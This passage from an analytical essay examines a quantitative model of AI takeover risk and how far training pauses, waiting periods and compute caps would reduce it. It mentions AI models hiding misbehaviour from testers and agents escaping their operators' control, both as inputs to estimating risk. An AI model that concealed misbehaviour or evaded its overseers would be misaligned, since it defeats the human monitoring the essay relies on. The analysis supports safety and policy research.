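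Other legacies of a pause could make the tail larger. If a pause gives more countries time to build very capable AI of their own, more such systems will exist afterwards, each with its own state hazard. The surveillance and police powers that governments need to enforce a long pause could outlast it and help someone build the kind of permanent totalitarian regime that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. These effects could cancel the benefit of a pause without being large. With a transition hazard of 0.5 and a tail of 1.0, a pause that halves the transition hazard but makes the tail 25 percent larger leaves the eventual probability of catastrophe unchanged.

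## Where the numbers come from and how uncertainty changes them

Most of the percentages given so far for Gan's takeoff scenario come from one paragraph in *How to pace the US frontier*. In it, the AI Futures Project gives figures "for the sake of example" to show how a legal limit on monthly risk might work. Hypothetical outside assessors supply the 18 months and the 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff. They also judge that a safety-case regime, which caps each company's assessed risk, could cut the 75 percent to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group gives no calculation for either percentage and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

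### From a worked example to a learning rate

Gan says plainly that the scenario's numbers show what these judgments imply and are not estimates. The main inputs have three kinds of origin.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length and risk of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months, 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk under a safety-case regime | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Time a rival would need to catch up | About a year | AI Futures Project's estimate |
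| Share of hazard that is state hazard | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Share of hazard in the upper half of the capability range | 75% | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption, in line with the trend in training since the early 2010s |
| Learning rate m | 8.3% of later hazard removed per month | Fitted by Gan to the 40% figure |

Only the growth of computing power is based on a measured trend. The 18-month figure matches the longest median in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same period. Those medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

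The example contains no value for m. Gan's 8.3 percent a month comes from treating the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and assuming that computing power does not grow during the pause.

The two policies are quite different, however. The AI Futures Project favours the safety-case regime partly because it would slow developers late in the takeoff, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable, whereas Gan's pause adds all its time at the beginning. The regime would also reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs, monitoring their systems more closely and withdrawing models that misbehave. Gan's fit attributes all of these benefits to a year of safety research. If half of the proportional fall in hazard came from safer designs and closer monitoring, m would be about half the fitted value, and the year's pause would leave a 57 percent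 chance of catastrophe.

Even the year of delay is an inference. The AI Futures Project converts its 40 percent into a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Divided among three companies, that is 0.95 percent a month each over 18 months, but only 0.57 percent over 30 months. The example therefore fits the original 18-month takeoff better than one lasting a year longer.

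Other evidence suggests that the fitted m is too low. The rule in Gan's model that most resembles the safety-case regime is the cap on monthly hazard, which leaves a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe at the fitted m. When research is 1.5 times as productive, a cap that uses the same year of delay leaves about 15 percent. If Gan had fitted m to the cap instead of the pause, m would have been between 1 and 1.5 times its present value. So the direction of the error is unclear, and the 40 percent should carry little weight as a forecast of a pause's effect.

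### Lower estimates of the baseline risk

Other estimates are much lower. Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by 2100 is 25 percent, and Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The 75 percent measures something different, because it assumes that a takeoff happens and that nobody slows it down. Someone could consistently hold both the 75 and 25 percent estimates if they gave a full-speed takeoff a one-in-three chance before 2100 and saw no other route to a takeover.

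In the second of the *Pacing* essays, Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a fair objection to forecasts that don't specify a policy, but it applies less to the 75 percent figure, which specifies one.

Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming each time that the year-long pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before. The last column gives the cap on the industry's monthly hazard that would delay development by a year.

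| Catastrophe without a pause | Cumulative hazard | Catastrophe with the pause | Fall in points | Matching monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 40.0% | 35.0 | 0.0492 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 10.1% | 14.9 | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 3.8% | 6.2 | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.0018 |

The benefit in percentage points falls by more than 90 percent from the top row to the bottom, but the pause helps in every row. Lowering the baseline shrinks the hazard of waiting and the hazard still ahead by the same factor. Their ratio doesn't change, so a pause needs the same rate of learning to offset the risk of waiting. With a 5 percent baseline, a year's pause still removes far more risk than the background hazard adds at the 0.1 percent a year used for the single launch. Economic or political harms from a pause could more easily outweigh a benefit of 3 points than one of 35.

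This reassuring result depends on scaling the whole curve. People who give low estimates may instead think that today's systems are as dangerous as Gan assumes, but that later ones will be much safer than Gan assumes. If the first system keeps its state hazard of 0.00235 a month but the total hazard ahead is only 0.105 (the 10 percent row), safety research has to remove 2.2 percent of the later hazard each month for a pause to lower the total probability of catastrophe, compared with 0.17 percent in the original scenario. The fitted m is well above 2.2 percent, but a quarter of the fitted m would be below it.

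Gan's model of racing companies is more sensitive to its risk estimates. No level of commercial competition makes the three labs race at the assumed speed if racing carries a risk below about 11.8 percent, or if the safety-case regime leaves a risk above about 49 percent. The calculations about one lab's restraint therefore can't be applied directly to the survey medians.

### Why the learning rate is the weakest input

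To measure m, researchers would have to know the chance of an event that has never happened, both before and after a piece of safety work. Informed people disagree widely about m. In the September essay, Amodei argues that slower progress would let risk prevention keep up, which is true only if m is well above zero. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research.

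Larsen and Dean (2026), two of Lifland's colleagues, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap on the computing power used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". If that means the risk stays above 50 percent after a year's delay, and the delay works like Gan's pause, then m is at most 70 percent of the fitted value. The fitted value is based on a 40 percent figure from the same organisation three months earlier. The two judgments concern different policies, so they may be compatible, but the group's views constrain m only loosely.

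Uncertainty about m also makes a pause less effective than the average m suggests. Suppose safety research is equally likely to achieve nothing or to be twice as productive as in Gan's fit. The average m still equals the fitted value, but a year's pause at the start of the takeoff leaves a risk of 75.7 percent in the first case and 17.1 percent in the second, for an average of 46.4 percent instead of 40. Each additional unit of learning removes less hazard than the one before, so a high m lowers the risk by less than an equally low m raises it.

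The same uncertainty can change whether a late pause lowers or raises the risk. A 12-month pause in month 15, with safety research at its usual share of computing power, lowers the risk to 66.6 percent at the fitted m. If research achieves nothing, the pause raises it to 86.5 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, the average risk is 76.5 percent, slightly worse than with no pause. An early pause is much safer in this respect because it adds so little exposure.

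These examples hold the risk without a pause at 75 percent for every value of m. That risk could instead vary with m, because developers also do safety research when there is no pause. In Gan's scenario, this research has reduced the final system's hazard by a factor of 4.7 by the time the system is complete. If the systems are as dangerous as Gan assumes but research has only half the fitted productivity, the risk without a pause rises to 93.5 percent. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it rises to 97.9 percent.

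This choice can reverse a conclusion. If research is half as productive, the monthly cap raises the risk from 75 to 81.6 percent when the baseline is held fixed, but lowers it from 93.5 to 88.1 percent when the danger of the systems is held fixed. The second comparison is normally the right one for someone who learns that safety methods work less well than expected, because less effective methods also raise the risk without a pause. The first comparison suits people who agree on the overall risk but disagree about how much of it research could remove.

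### How much productivity a guarantee needs

Gan calculates how large m must be for a regulator to be able to promise limits on both monthly danger and delay. The industry-wide cap is 0.0492 a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.

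At the fitted m, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the fit, 30 months is too short, and no policy can fulfil both promises. This test is lenient because it leaves no computing power for building the system.

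The most cautious version of learn-then-replay meets both guarantees if m is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Gan's results do not show whether any policy works when m is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value. Both thresholds are the same for baseline risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, provided the cap falls with the baseline risk.

Better evidence about m would also save money. A regulator who could rule out only values below 0.69 would have to impose a policy that costs customers 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A regulator who could rule out every value below the fitted one could choose a policy that costs 4.1 percent. This less strict policy would still leave an 8 percent risk, compared with 2 percent under the stricter policy at the same m.

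The most direct way to measure m would be to hold a model fixed. Outside assessors could estimate its hazard, let researchers work on it for six months, and then estimate the hazard again. The proportional fall would be a measure of m, though it would still depend on judgment. The AI Futures Project wants assessors with employee-level access to companies to make such estimates. It notes that the evaluation group METR already has similar access at Anthropic and publishes a risk report, but without quantitative estimates of risk.

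Researchers can also count how often a model misbehaves before and after they apply a safety method. These counts are more objective, but they mostly measure frequent, minor failures. A method might remove 90 percent of the misbehaviour that testers can see but none of the concealed misbehaviour, which probably accounts for more of the catastrophic risk. The tests are therefore more useful for finding methods that fail than for measuring how much danger a method removes.

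### Averaging over what nobody knows

Someone who is unsure about the cumulative hazard, H, should calculate the probability of catastrophe for each possible value and then average the probabilities. Averaging the hazards first gives the wrong answer. Suppose H is equally likely to be 0.1, because alignment is easy, or 2, because it is hard. The probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent in the easy case and 86.5 percent in the hard case, so the average is 48 percent. The average hazard is 1.05, which would correspond to a probability of 65 percent.

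The gap arises because once hazard is high, increasing it further adds little to the probability of catastrophe. In a world with H = 2, catastrophe is already likely, so raising H to 4 would add only 12 percentage points to that world's risk but double its contribution to the average hazard.

A pause has different effects on P depending on which case it improves. The table leaves out the hazard of waiting.

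| Effect of the pause | H if alignment is easy | H if alignment is hard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2 | 48.0% |
| Halves both hazards | 0.05 | 1 | 34.0% |
| Halves only the lower hazard | 0.05 | 2 | 45.7% |
| Halves only the higher hazard | 0.1 | 1 | 36.4% |

About five sixths of the benefit of halving the hazard in both the easy and hard cases comes from the hard case. That is awkward for supporters of a pause, because the problems that make AI dangerous may also be the ones that research solves slowly. If a year of work halves the hazard only when alignment is easy, the pause lowers the risk by only two points. An estimate of m from today's relatively tractable problems may be a poor guide to the hard case.

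Deriving a single hazard from the headline figure also causes errors. A hazard of 0.654 gives the same 48 percent risk, but halving it gives 27.9 percent, about six points below the correct 34. Gan makes this kind of conversion when turning 75 percent into a cumulative hazard of 1.386, but the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about alignment suggests that its 75 percent is better read as an average over easier and harder cases.

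In an extreme case, a 75 percent risk could reflect a three-in-four chance that H is 10 and a one-in-four chance that it is zero. A pause that halved the hazard would then lower the risk by only half a percentage point, to 74.5 percent, because catastrophe is almost certain whether H is 5 or 10. If H were known to be 1.386, the same pause would lower the risk from 75 to 50 percent. Two people who both say 75 percent can therefore disagree by a factor of about fifty on how much a pause would lower the risk, even if they agree on how much it would reduce the hazard.

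### What survival reveals

Survival is evidence about which case is true. In the example, a world with H = 0.1 survives the whole transition 90.5 percent of the time, and a world with H = 2 survives 13.5 percent of the time. People who gave the two cases even odds and then survived should therefore put the probability of the easy case, H = 0.1, at 0.905/(0.905 + 0.135), or 87 percent. Their estimate rises because most worlds with H = 2 don't survive, even though the risk in each case is unchanged.

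If the transition lasts ten years at a steady pace, the hazard is 0.01 a year in the easy case and 0.2 in the hard one. The average starts at 0.105 a year. Among the worlds that survive all ten years, it is about 0.035, two thirds lower, even though the hazard in each world stays constant. Statisticians see the same pattern in studies of lifetimes, where the frailest members of a population die first and the survivors seem to grow more robust.

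People would probably give a pause in the middle of the transition some of the credit for this decline. Survivors are still right to revise their expectations. After four safe years, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining six is 26 percent if they update their odds, compared with 38 percent if they keep them even, so a pause at that point has less expected danger left to remove.

We learn much less from surviving a pause. Suppose the hazard of waiting is a fiftieth of the total hazard of development, or 0.002 in the easy case and 0.04 in the hard one. A pause without a catastrophe then raises the probability of the easy case only from 50 to 51 percent. If existing systems are equally dangerous in both cases, the probability does not change. Several calm years during a pause would therefore give governments almost no evidence that development can safely resume.

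Near misses are better evidence about the hazard than survival is, because people remain to count them whichever case is true. A series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their operators' control would be more likely in the hard case, so it would raise the estimate of the hazard ahead. The weakness of this evidence is that nobody knows how many small losses of control to expect for each catastrophic one.

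### The shape of the curve

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also little evidence of how the hazard changes with capability. Gan assumes that the hazard rises ninefold per unit of capability, but someone else might spread it evenly over the same range. Both curves can have a total risk of 75 percent, an equal split between state and step hazard, and the same value of m.

By Gan's formulas, a 12-month pause at the start leaves a 40 percent risk with the steep curve and 43 percent with the flat one. The choice of curve matters more if the pause starts in month 15, when it lowers the risk to 66.6 percent with the steep curve but raises it slightly, to 75.5 percent, with the flat one. By then, the flat curve has less danger left to reduce, and the system on hold is more dangerous.

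We would learn very slowly from experience which of these curves is right. The chance of surviving the first 12 months of the takeoff is 85 percent with the steep curve and 66 percent with the flat one. After a safe year, with only six months of the takeoff left, someone who started out thinking the curves equally likely would give the steep one a 56 percent chance of being right.

Health economists face a milder form of this problem when a clinical trial ends while most patients are still alive. Several curves may fit the trial data equally well but imply very different lifetimes afterwards, so the long-run estimate depends heavily on which curve the analyst picks. An estimate of eventual AI risk depends even more on the assumed curve, because a trial records some deaths while there are no AI catastrophes to count. The slow-falling tails after the transition make the problem worse.

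### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of pause

Anthropic's training delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) about Amodei's second essay. But D, the length of the pause in the equations, is only two to three days, because that is how much later the AI Futures Project expects dangerous capabilities to arrive.

Suppose every frontier company made the same delay just as Gan's takeoff began. At the fitted m, a delay of two and a half days would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 74.8 percent. Stopping all capability progress for six weeks would lower it to 70.9 percent. Using six weeks as D would therefore overstate the reduction in cumulative hazard about sixteenfold.

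Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build the next, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) ran these waits through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland similarly estimates that the 14-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and that the longer waits would delay it by 3.5 to 5 months.

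| Measure | Modelled delay | Later hazard removed if the delay acts as an early pause |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 0.7% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 10% |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 30% |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | 64% |

The last column uses Gan's fitted m and assumes that every company takes part. It is too optimistic for the two waits. Their delay builds up over the takeoff, so the extra safety knowledge arrives too late to protect the early steps, and some of the added time falls when systems are already dangerous. The waits are a shorter version of the lag on research models. That lag raises the total risk in Gan's scenario if safety research is only a quarter as productive as the fit implies.

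Lifland still sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice, since a company that has tried a short wait will know better how to carry out a longer one. The training delay might also give Anthropic time to improve its security so that its models are harder to steal, which would lower the hazard from rivals. The estimate of two to three days covers only the arrival of dangerous capabilities and leaves out any such benefit.
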